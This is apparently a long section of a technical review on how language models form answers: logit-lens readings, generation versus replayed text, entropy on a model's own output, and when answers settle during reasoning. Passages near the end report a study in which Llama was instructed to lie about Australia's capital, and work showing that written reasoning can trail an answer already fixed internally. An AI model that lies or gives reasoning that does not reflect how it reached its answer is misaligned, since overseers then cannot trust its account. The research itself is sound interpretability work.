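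The same experiment also shows that a small cosine proves little. After training on counting, accuracy had doubled even though the cosine, at 0.028, was still below the 0.032 that Garcia treats as nearly perpendicular. A slight tilt toward a row can change the answer if the state moves far enough or if the competing logits are close.

A model can also perform well despite low alignment. On questions in more natural language, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% correctly, although the cosine was only 0.015. The model could write up to 15 tokens before giving a number, and Garcia argues that these extra steps let it get around the mismatch. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, probe directions had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48 with the rows for the answer letters, and retraining those rows lowered the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. This is consistent with output repairs helping only when the rows are a poor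 match, but letters and counts differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested whether changing the state along the count direction changes the answer. They used lists of repeated characters and six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, they moved the state along the count direction that a probe had found. The answer stayed the same at almost every layer they tested, even for list lengths that the models normally count correctly.

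Copying the entire final-layer state from another prompt transferred that prompt's first answer token, even when Dai and Fan then reset the readable count to its old value. The models therefore output the answer along other directions. In three of the six models, shifting the count at every item's position from the middle layers onward also moved the answer, so later layers in those models use the count before the models have to output it at the final position.

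Given these results, a low cosine is not enough to explain a counting error. A count direction with no direct effect on the output is normal even in models that count correctly, because other layers convert the count into an answer. Garcia's measurements are consistent with a failure of that conversion in Qwen3-8B, but the angle alone cannot identify which component failed.

Late layers may also convert the count correctly and then overwrite it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* found that Llama-3.2-3B answered "14" for a list of ten identical words. Replacing the layer-26 feed-forward output with its average from lists of different words gave these answers:

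| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The answers now roughly follow the count, although the output weights are unchanged. Putting commas between the ten words also restored the correct answer. Only a few prompts support this result, but this model's output rows can evidently express the count when a late layer does not interfere.

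### Preferring an answer and choosing its letter

Multiple-choice questions add a step between an encoded answer and the output. A model that favors the option labeled "B" still has to raise the logit of "B", a token whose meaning depends entirely on the prompt, so it could favor the correct option but output the wrong letter.

Deng had found that middle layers can temporarily favor the wrong answer. Deng also used 96 pairs of short scenarios to test the effect of answer format. Both scenarios in a pair offered the same two options, but the correct option differed. The models first answered in free text, and a rule extracted "A" or "B" from each response. Deng then scored each option by the probability of its full wording, without using the letters.

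| Model | Free generation | Full option phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 54.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 68.8% | 71.9% |

Llama gained 30 pairs out of 96, while Qwen gained only three. Deng attributes the failures in free generation partly to weak label binding, meaning the model does not reliably connect its preferred option with that option's letter. Results from damaging late layers support a distinction between preferring an option and connecting it with its letter. The damage changed answers scored by phrase mainly on pairs where the middle layers had leaned strongly toward the wrong option, and answers scored by letter mainly where that lean was weak.

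Accuracy alone isn't enough to determine how much of Llama's gain comes from removing the letters, because phrase scoring also changes two other things. The model no longer has to write an answer in a form that the extraction rule recognizes. The scoring is also more lenient, because Deng again subtracts one scenario's margin from the other's. Suppose the model scores "red" above "blue" by 3 when "red" is correct and by 1 when "blue" is correct. The pair counts as correct because the margin shifts in the right direction, even though "red" scores higher both times. Scoring letters and phrases with the same subtraction would isolate the effect of the labels.

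## Comparing supplied text with text the model wrote

Llama-8B did better on Deng's scenarios when Deng scored supplied answers than when the model wrote its own, and one of Garcia's counting repairs worked at a fixed position but failed in generation. Given the same tokens, a causal transformer computes the same hidden states whether it wrote them or a researcher supplied them, so these gaps don't show that a model computes differently while it writes. Apart from rounding errors, the differences come from the history (all the tokens up to the current position) and the choice of target.

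### Same tokens, same states

In a decoder-only transformer with fixed weights, the hidden state after layer l at position t depends only on the tokens up to that position:

h_(l,t) = F_l(x_1, x_2, …, x_t)

The formula is the same whether the model or someone else chose the tokens. During generation, the model computes the states for one new position at a time. In a replay, a researcher supplies the finished text and the model processes all positions in one pass. The later tokens are present from the start, but they can't affect earlier states.

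Generation usually uses a cache of the attention keys and values from earlier positions, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) compared cached keys and values with ones recomputed from the residual stream. They matched bit for bit in every model with full attention, where each position can draw on all earlier ones.

A faithful replay needs the whole history, including the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. It also needs the original tokens, because tokenizing the saved text again can produce different ones. If a model wrote "Warsaw" as "War" and "saw", the tokenizer might turn the saved word into a single token. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which tries to detect a model's own text from its middle-layer states, considers detectors given the original prompt and detectors given only the response.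 Without the prompt, the states generally differ from those the model had while writing.

### How large the rounding errors are

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Generation and replay often group the additions differently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the grouping can also depend on how many requests a server handles at once.

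The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. A rounding error can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text.

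Replaying stored tokens keeps the history fixed, but the probabilities can still shift. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) replayed a greedy response from Qwen3-8B that contained the words "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Most of the probabilities nearly matched those from generation. At "that", however, the replay gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon followed by line breaks instead of the token that greedy decoding had chosen.

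The size of the error depends on how many digits the computer keeps. In *ScaleRLT*, Lu, Ni and Li (2026) tested Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its states through the same layers several times. With 32-bit numbers, an ordinary one-pass replay changed a token's log-probability by at most 0.0008. With the less precise 16-bit format bf16, the largest change was 1.6, a factor of about 5 in probability. When the replay used the same batches, order of operations and attention software as generation, it matched generation bit for bit in all 195 tests.

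Other work traces the mismatch to arithmetic. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) made it about 24 times smaller by switching from bf16 to fp16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) eliminated it on Qwen3-8B. These studies compare output probabilities, so anyone using a lens should also measure the error at the layers it reads.

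Supplied and self-generated text still differ after the numerical error is removed. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting a token's probability after a given history does not correct how often that history occurs.

### Exposure bias

Language models learn mostly through teacher forcing, a method that *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the true preceding tokens. If it predicts "Canada" where the text has "Ireland", it still uses "Ireland" to predict the token after that. During generation, it would use "Canada". This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as covariate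 shift, in which a model keeps the same weights but receives inputs from a different distribution.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this mismatch does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulate in text from models trained on supplied text, while *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questions whether errors accumulate or the model recovers from them. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats the mismatch as a generalization problem, because a model that perfectly matched the distribution of its training text would produce histories like those it learned from. Reinforcement learning on a model's own responses should also reduce the mismatch.

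Supplied text can make a model look more capable than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examined methods for changing individual facts in a model's weights. All of them scored lower when the model had to generate the answer than when it received the correct preceding tokens, which stop an early mistake from affecting the rest of the answer.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that such scores can be misleading. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 factual questions, and its own answer disagreed with the reference answer on about two thirds of them. On those questions, the model still ranked 37.6% of the reference answer's tokens first when it was given the preceding reference tokens. The figure was only slightly higher, 40.6%, on questions where the answers agreed. The later tokens of a reference answer are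 often easy to predict from the earlier ones whatever the question was, as "York" is after "New". A steep rise for a reference token may therefore depend on the supplied words just before it.

### Why the emitted token always finishes first

Under greedy decoding, the model emits the token with the highest final logit. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output calculation, and Rana confirmed that the two distributions matched for every prompt. A plot of the emitted token's rank across layers must therefore end at 1, so reaching first place is not evidence of commitment. Greedy decoding also guarantees that continuing a greedy response from any of its own prefixes gives the same answer. The token's path to first place can still be informative, because it shows when the token took the lead and which other tokens it passed. The final margin must be positive, but its size can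 vary.

A study that tracks reference tokens in supplied text and emitted tokens in self-generated text builds a difference into its comparison, because a reference token can finish at any rank. Suppose a model gives "million" a probability of 60% and "billion" 40%, and real texts continue in the same proportions. Under greedy decoding, the emitted token is always "million", so its final probability is 60%. The reference token is "million" in 60% of texts and "billion" in the rest, so its average final probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The emitted token's curve ends 8 percentage points higher even though the model and the preceding text are the same.

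If the model samples its token according to these probabilities, the emitted token also has an average final probability of 52%. Sampling therefore makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on the model's confidence. The average log-probability of a sampled token is the sum of p · log p over the vocabulary, or the negative of the distribution's entropy. Tokens sampled from a lower-entropy distribution therefore have a higher average log-probability, whether or not they are correct.

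### How an early wrong token changes the later target

Suppose a reference text reads "The Poolbeg power station is in Ireland, near Dublin". A model generating its own version writes "Canada" instead of "Ireland" and then continues with ", near". The final logits for the next token might be:

| History | "Dublin" | "Toronto" | Emitted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied: "… is in Ireland, near" | 12 | 5 | Dublin |
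| Self-generated: "… is in Canada, near" | 6 | 11 | Toronto |

The margin of the reference token, "Dublin", over "Toronto" is +7 after the supplied text and −5 after the self-generated text. The emitted token leads both times, by 7 and then by 5, so a researcher who tracks only emitted tokens would see a successful rise in each case and miss the error. Tracking only "Dublin" might lead to the conclusion that the late layers failed to retrieve it, although "Toronto" fits the sentence the model has begun. The place to look for the error is the earlier position where the model chose "Canada", because the two histories are identical up to that choice.

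The example is based on a real mistake that Wang, Isola and Cheung describe in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. OLMo3-7B-Think guessed that Poolbeg was in Canada and then placed it near Toronto.

Zhou measured how a single token affects answers to grade-school math problems. At the first meaningful word where a base model and its instruction-tuned version differed, Zhou forced one of the two choices and let the instruction-tuned model continue. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.9% of problems correctly when its own word was used and 71.7% when the base model's was. One token can change the final answer, though the effect was small on average.

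### A check with four histories

To separate the effects of history and target, a researcher can use the same prompts with four histories:

| History | Who wrote the response | How the tracked model processes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text | A person or a dataset | Replay |
| Another model's response | A different model | Replay |
| Own response, replayed | The tracked model | Replay |
| Live generation | The tracked model | One token at a time |

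At each position, the researcher follows two targets, the next token of the text and the tracked model's top choice. All responses should use the same chat format. For the model's own response, sampling is more useful than greedy decoding, because greedy decoding makes the two targets the same token at every position.

Averaging over all positions would mix easy and difficult predictions. The model is likely to be nearly certain at more positions in its own text than in supplied text, and one text may have more function words, which tend to settle earlier than nouns. The researcher should therefore compare positions where the target is the same type of token and has a similar final probability, such as 80% to 90%.

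Matching the current token helps too, since its embedding can remain in the residual stream. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the lens readings for one prompt from those for another. When one prompt ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", common endings for those words dominated the difference, and the subjects of the prompts, a novel and a lecture, emerged only at layers 30 to 32. The paper also recommends matching the predicted next token, so that the shared prediction cancels. This also lets the four-history check compare every state with the same output row.

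The check gives four comparisons:

| Comparison | Prediction | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Own response replayed and live generation, same target | The same readings at every layer, apart from rounding | Different tokens, a missing prompt or a software error |
| Own and another model's response, top choice | Similar paths after matching, if authorship has no separate effect | The model's own text makes its choice readable earlier or later |
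| Reference text and another model's response, top choice | Similar paths after matching, if neither style nor subject matters | The kind of text affects the path |
| Text's next token and top choice, same history | Identical paths where the tokens agree; where they differ, the text's token finishes lower | An error in the analysis |

When the text's next token differs from the model's top choice, the text's token may still have ranked first at an earlier layer. That would mean later layers replaced it, which a plot of the top choice alone might not show.

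If a model's own text makes it more certain, matching for final probability removes that effect and leaves only differences in the path to that probability, so the researcher should also report the unmatched results. History may have little effect on one measure but a larger effect on another. Zhou found almost the same interaction between early and late layers after histories from the base model (+1.49 logits) and from the instruction-tuned model (+1.51), but did not compare full lens curves.

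### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared a model's own responses with those of other models, using the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −sum over tokens v of p(v) · ln p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 questions. Each model then processed all five sets of answers as if they were its own turn in a chat. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers, which makes it unlikely that one model's answers were easier for all the models to predict. As further evidence, the base version of Llama had almost the same average entropy on the Llama chat model's answers as on the others.

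The paper reports that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 on web text, but those texts also differ in subject, style and format. In a more controlled comparison, between a model's own answers and those of other models, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters. The difference was smaller in smaller models and essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters.

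G. and Lindsey followed the effect through the training of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Training stage | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example responses | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected responses | Lower in every format tested |
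| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Lower still, especially outside the assistant's turn |

Fine-tuning and DPO do not require a model to train on responses it has just generated, so the effect can arise without such training, although reinforcement learning strengthened it.

### What the model could be responding to

The hidden state has no separate input for authorship, so any difference must come from the tokens. One clue is that a model's own text consists of tokens it considered likely. To test whether this lowers entropy, G. and Lindsey added different tokens to the same context and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They defined a token's surprise, S, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it, and fitted a straight line:

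(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the added token, and H′ is the entropy after it. H is also the average surprise of a token sampled from the distribution, so S − H, where S is the added token's surprise, measures how much more surprising that token was than expected. Entropy rose after tokens that were more surprising than expected and fell after those that were less surprising. The slope, a, was similar in the base and chat versions of Llama. But in chat format the intercept, β, was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

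They also steered the hidden states along directions that track surprise. Steering toward high surprise raised the output entropy, and steering toward low surprise lowered it. At least part of the apparent self-recognition may therefore be a response to a run of likely tokens. Matching the surprise of recent tokens in the four-history check would help show whether anything else about a model's own text matters.

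Lower entropy doesn't show that readout alignment rises earlier. If only two tokens matter, a final logit margin of 1 gives an entropy of 0.58 nats, and a margin of 4 gives 0.09. The larger margin might have built up over twenty layers or appeared entirely in the last one. G. and Lindsey did not measure how hidden states align with output rows from layer to layer, so their results don't show whether alignment rises earlier.

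### Separate directions for entropy

G. and Lindsey also sorted the hidden states of the 80-layer Llama by a quantity such as entropy or surprise, divided them into groups, and averaged each group. The averages formed ordered curves. The curves for the base model on web text lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those for the chat model on its own responses.

This comparison changes the model, the format and the author at once. As a control, G. and Lindsey kept the chat model and the format fixed but replaced the model's responses in a conversation with ones from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions remained nearly perpendicular. A probe that predicts entropy on supplied text might therefore fail on text the model wrote. But authorship may not be the only cause. A much smaller model wrote the replacements, which may also have been more surprising or less accurate.

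It is unclear how much of the curves' shape carries over. The main text gives values of 0.2 to 0.5 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation, where 1 is a perfect match. The appendix gives values of at least 0.79 for six of eight quantities at layer 21. It also reports slightly negative cosines at that layer, while the main text describes them as near zero across the layers.

Steering along the entropy directions also had little effect on the output. In chat, steering toward groups whose entropy ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats. The angle between two entropy directions does not measure how either one aligns with the output row for "Dublin", so the entropy directions could differ completely between the two kinds of text while the answer's readout alignment stayed the same.

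### Openings that don't fit the prompt

Text that a model wrote for one prompt can act like text from another source when it follows a different prompt. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct pairs of prompts such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting" and "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They then started its response with "Haggis is", a supplied opening (or "prefill") taken from the model's own greedy answer to the haggis prompt.

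Entropy was higher over the next few hundred tokens when the prefill followed the open-ended prompt. This happened in all eight subject areas tested, including sports, inventions and philosophers. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a topic narrowed what could come next.

G. and Lindsey attribute the chat model's result to a conflict between the prefill and a topic the model had already chosen. Its free responses to the open-ended prompts did concentrate on a few topics. But the comparison also changes the prompt, and a request to describe haggis may make the rest of the text easier for a chat model to predict. Prefilling the open-ended prompt with the topic the model usually picks would be a useful control.

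The chat model could also report many of the prefills when asked to check for them. This ability seems to work differently from the effect on entropy. After the model finished its response, the researchers replaced the cached keys and values of the prompt's tokens with those from the paired prompt, which could reverse the model's verdict without changing the response. Changing them only along directions related to entropy and surprise left the verdict the same, while making only the rest of the change reproduced the full effect. Asking a model whether it wrote a passage is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how it processed the passage.

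### When another model processes the text

Wang, Isola and Cheung tested how the same text affects different models. They gave Qwen3-14B captions for 1,024 Wikipedia images, asked it to imagine each scene, and collected its last-layer states over 128 generated tokens. Their score is high when captions of visually similar images produce similar hidden states. They call this alignment, but it compares the states with the output of an image model, not with the language model's output weights.

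As Qwen3 processed its own responses, the score changed in phases. The responses typically began with a generic opening, repeated the prompt, recalled facts and then described the scene. In a separate test, the researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a direct answer. The score rose sharply before the text gave any details of the scene, so a generic supplied phrase can change the states that follow.

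They then had Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-7B-Think process each other's responses. The phases disappeared when a model processed text it had not written. Averaging over more tokens steadily improved Qwen3's score on its own text, but on OLMo3's text the score rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that statements such as OLMo3's claim about Canada conflict with what Qwen3 encodes about Poolbeg.

OLMo3 scored higher on Qwen3's responses than on its own, perhaps because Qwen3's were more accurate. The disappearance of the phases shows that they depend on both the text and the model processing it. It is less clear whether they depend on which model wrote the text, because two models may respond differently to any passage. Testing both models on a third model's responses would help distinguish an effect of authorship from a general difference between the models.

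In the paper, averaged states from generated tokens also scored higher (0.410) than those from the prompt (0.184). The two scores come from different tokens at different positions, so the gap does not show that generation and teacher forcing produce different states. Feeding the generated responses back to the model after their original prompts should give 0.410 again, apart from rounding errors.

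The score also cannot replace a layer-by-layer test of readout alignment, because rotating every state in a layer the same way leaves the score unchanged but generally changes the logits. Two layers could therefore have the same similarity to the image model while one favors "Dublin" and the other "Toronto".

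## Settling on an answer before writing it

A model that reasons in writing writes dozens or thousands of tokens before it states its answer, and the answer it favors can change at any of them. Zhang and colleagues measure commitment time, the point where that preference settles, without a lens or a probe.

### Scoring every answer at every position

Suppose a response must end with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each position t before the verdict, the researchers append each ending to the text so far and add up the log-probabilities of the appended tokens:

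S_t(y) = sum over tokens i of log p(y_i | text up to t, y_1 … y_(i−1))

If an answer has several accepted wordings, they add up the probabilities of the wordings and take the logarithm of the total. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds:

δ_t = S_t(yes) − S_t(no)

A positive δ_t favors "yes". If we consider only these two answers, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ_t)), so log-odds of 2 mean about 88%. In the middle of a calculation, the model is unlikely to write either ending, but δ_t depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.0004 for the "yes" ending and 0.0001 for the other give log-odds of 1.39, or 80% for "yes".

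The endings "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no" both contain "Verdict:", so its probability cancels in their log-odds. If each answer has only one wording and "yes" and "no" are single tokens, the log-odds equal the final-layer logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" after "Verdict:" is inserted.

The answer onset is the first token at which a text-matching rule can identify the answer. Commitment time is the earliest position before the onset where the preferred answer is the one the model eventually writes, the log-odds are at least 2 in absolute value, and the preference does not flip again before the onset. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

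Here is a made-up trace in which the model writes "yes" as its ninth token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +2.4 | −1.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +3.1 | +6.0 |

The commitment time is 5 and the lead is 4 tokens. "Yes" stays ahead from position 3 onward, but its log-odds don't reach 2 until position 5. Position 1 doesn't count because the preference flips at position 2. The dip to +1.7 doesn't affect the commitment time, since later readings only have to keep the same sign.

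### Leads in four tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four versions of a short arithmetic task and used greedy decoding. They later repeated the experiment with more tightly controlled output formats.

| Task | Accuracy | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead | Mean lead in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a + b + c + d even? | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same question, reworded prompt | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
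| Same question, "affirmative" or "negative" | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 84.4% | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Every lead is at least 1 token by definition, so only its size is informative. Raising the threshold from 2 to 8 shortened the mean leads in the first experiment, but they were still between 13.7 and 20.8 tokens.

The leads do not show that the model settled on an answer before its text revealed it. In the original task, the model has to write the total on the third line and "even" or "odd" on the fourth, but the matching rule detects only the verdict on the fifth. The lead of 3.5 tokens in the repeat is about the distance from "even" to "yes". The median lead in the first experiment was 10 tokens, which by a rough count reaches back to the point where the model finishes writing the total. The comparison task is better evidence of early settling, because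 the model's preference typically settled within the first few tokens.

The model also settled on wrong answers. Of its 10 errors in the comparison task, 8 met the rule for commitment. Their mean lead was 18.6 tokens, compared with 32.9 for correct answers. The model's preference flipped an average of 5.5 times before these errors and 0.7 times before correct answers.

Like commitment depth, commitment time is known only afterward. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that stops during generation, once the log-odds reach 2 and the last three available signs agree. On the original task, the answer at that point matched the final one only 52% of the time. The rule stopped an average of 42.9 tokens before the onset, and the average onset was at token 43.1, so it must usually have stopped at the first token, when there were no earlier signs to compare. Rules that waited until a set fraction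 of the response had passed matched the final answer in 90% to 100% of held-out responses.

### Why a greedy rollout proves nothing

Stopping a model halfway and letting it continue by greedy decoding will always lead to the same answer, apart from rounding errors, so this simpler test can't show when the model settled on that answer. Each greedy choice depends only on the text so far, so restarting after token 20 produces the same token 21, which leads to the same token 22, and so on to the end.

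A model that does no arithmetic until its last line would pass this test from the first token. Log-odds avoid this problem because they compare the answers immediately, without the remaining text. Sampling many continuations also avoids it, but instead estimates how often the model would reach each answer after finishing its reasoning.

### Reading and steering the preference

The log-odds are easy to recover from hidden states. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the layer-21 state at each position, and the predictions correlated with the true log-odds at 0.93 to 0.96 on new responses to the same prompt type. Probes trained on three prompt types together did about as well. When the probes were tested on a type left out of training, the correlation fell to 0.77 for the original prompt, 0.73 for the prompt with changed answer words and 0.44 for the reworded prompt. Garcia's counting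 probes also pointed in different directions for different kinds of prompt.

A probe could score well just by detecting how far the response has progressed, since preferences tend to strengthen toward the end. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to divide each state into one set of eight numbers for the preference and another for progress. The preference set predicted the log-odds better, but the progress set still correlated with the log-odds at 0.40 to 0.72, so the separation was only partial.

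They also pushed the state at layer 24 along the probe's direction and recalculated the log-odds. At the highest strength, the log-odds moved the intended way in 68% of states, but by only 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.58. The preferred answer changed in 1.6% of states, and no written answer changed. The push was too weak to show whether the preference had become hard to reverse.

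### Answers readable before the response begins

Researchers had already found traces of later tokens in earlier states. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict several tokens ahead from one hidden state of GPT-J-6B. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state that predicts "New" might also contain information about "York".

Their best method inserted the state into another run of the model, after a prompt of ten trained vectors. It correctly predicted the token after the next one 48.4% of the time, more than twice as often as a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. But the second run also received the intervening token, such as "New", which explains part of this accuracy. A linear map that received only the hidden state was right 29.2% of the time. All the tests used contexts where the model had predicted the next token correctly,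 which probably made later tokens easier to predict.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found candidate answers at the chat-template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's question and the model's response. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in one word about the capital of Australia and applied the logit lens:

| Position | Readable in late layers | Predicted by the last layer |
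|---|---|---|
| Question mark | "Canberra" | Marker that ends the user's turn |
| Marker that opens the next turn's header | "New York", "Sydney", "Perth" | "assistant" |
| Last marker before the response | "Melbourne" | "Melbourne" |

The true answer and several possible lies were therefore readable before the response began, but none of these candidates was the final answer. At the first two positions, the last layer switched to the marker or word that the template requires next, so a plot of the next token at either position would not show the candidates.

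Candidate answers also appeared at these positions when the model told the truth. To test whether the response depended on this processing, Huan and colleagues set the feed-forward outputs at the template tokens to zero, five layers at a time. Doing this in the first half of the network often made the lying model tell the truth, but it had much less effect on truthful answers, perhaps because the model can retrieve "Canberra" again at the last position. An answer can therefore be readable before the response begins even if the response doesn't depend on that early appearance. The same caution applies to G. and Lindsey's suggestion that a chat model may choose a topic before its first output token.

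### Internal timing and written reasoning

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares when an answer becomes readable inside a model with when it appears in the written reasoning. It divides each response into steps and applies the logit lens at each step boundary. The correct answer counts as present internally if its token has a probability above 0.3, and as present in the text once it has appeared anywhere in the reasoning so far. Agreement is the share of steps where the two match.

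Suppose the lens's probability for the correct answer is 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over five steps, and the text first mentions that answer at step 4. The lens and the text disagree at steps 2 and 3, so they agree at 60% of the steps.

Agreement averaged 61.9% across nine models and seven benchmarks. The averages for individual models ranged from 50.1% for Qwen2.5-14B to 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Differences between tasks were larger:

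| Benchmark | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 4.4%, Qwen2.5-32B | 36.5%, DeepSeek-R1-14B |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 12.8%, Gemma 3 27B | 91.6%, DeepSeek-R1-7B |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 49.5%, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 91.4%, Llama-3.1-8B |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 52.6%, Gemma 3 27B | 73.8%, Llama-3.1-8B |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 69.5%, Gemma 3 27B | 81.2%, DeepSeek-R1-14B |

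The DeepSeek-R1 models here are Qwen2.5 models with further training on reasoning. This training left average agreement almost unchanged at 7 billion parameters, raised it by 5.6 percentage points at 14 billion and lowered it by 10.6 at 32 billion. Without the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the drop at 32 billion was 1.2 points.

High agreement does not always mean the text faithfully reflects the model's progress. If a model never reaches the correct answer, internally or in writing, the two measures agree at every step. This may explain the high agreement on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest science benchmark in the set. In a separate test on 40 GPQA-Diamond questions, Llama-3.1-8B got none right before the researchers asked it to check its work.

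The lens also shows which token the model is about to write, which may not be the answer it favors. In one solution by Qwen2.5-14B, the probability of the answer was still 0.00 at the step that showed an expression is at least 16. It rose to 1.00 at the next step, which stated that the minimum is 16. Zhang and colleagues' method might have detected the preference earlier, because it inserts the start of the verdict before comparing the answers.

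The paper's main conclusion is that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Of the classified mismatches, 58% were steps where the answer's probability changed by less than 0.02. But this can also happen when the text already contains the answer and the lens never shows it. An estimated 85% of the steps in that 58% came from responses where the lens did not show the answer two or more steps before the text did, so many of them may not follow an early internal choice.

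Changing the text gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced the words of such a step with words from another response, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for a nearby step. They also cut the reasoning off at one of these steps and asked the model for an answer. Compared with a cut at a nearby step, accuracy was 8.0 points higher on a logical deduction task, about the same on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and 4.5 points lower on PrOntoQA, though that drop could be chance. The comparison favors the chosen step because the researchers picked the one where the answer's probability was highest.

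### Layer curves and removing the answer direction

Within a single forward pass, the correct answer's probability was near chance in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and often rose sharply near the end. In 12 of 14 tests on Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise came in the last 13% of the layers. These probabilities come from a plain logit lens, so a change of coordinates may account for part of the late rise.

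To test whether the answer's direction matters, the researchers changed the state h along the answer's output row, scaled to length 1 and written d:

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

They tried α = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The table shows the share of responses that switched between correct and incorrect at whichever of four depths had the largest effect.

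| Model | MATH-500 | ProsQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 12% | 38% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40% | 55% | 10% |

The 55% figure comes from 11 of 20 responses at 86% of the model's depth. On MATH-500, the same model was most sensitive at 50% of its depth.

Only α = 1 removes the direction. At α = 10, the state's component along d is reversed and nine times its original size. At high values of α, some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect is general damage. Applying equally large changes along random directions would show how much of the effect is due to this damage.

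### Predictable, preferred and fixed

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A model might say the ball costs 10 cents if it had to answer at once, but reliably reach the correct answer, 5 cents, by working through the problem. Before it starts writing, its preferred answer is 10 cents, even though its final answer is predictably 5 cents. The answer is fixed only if later reasoning can no longer change it. Halfway through, the model may prefer 5 cents but still switch answers if someone inserts a false calculation.

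| Property of the answer | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Forecast the final answer with a probe or by sampling continuations |
| Preferred if asked now | Score the permitted answers or force an immediate reply |
| Fixed | Change the later reasoning and see whether the answer changes |

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested how well a probe could predict the final answers of five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. They measured how often the probe's "yes" score was higher before a response that ended in "yes" than before one that ended in "no"; guessing would give 50%. The result was at least 98.8% for spotting anachronisms, but only 69% to 88% for logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

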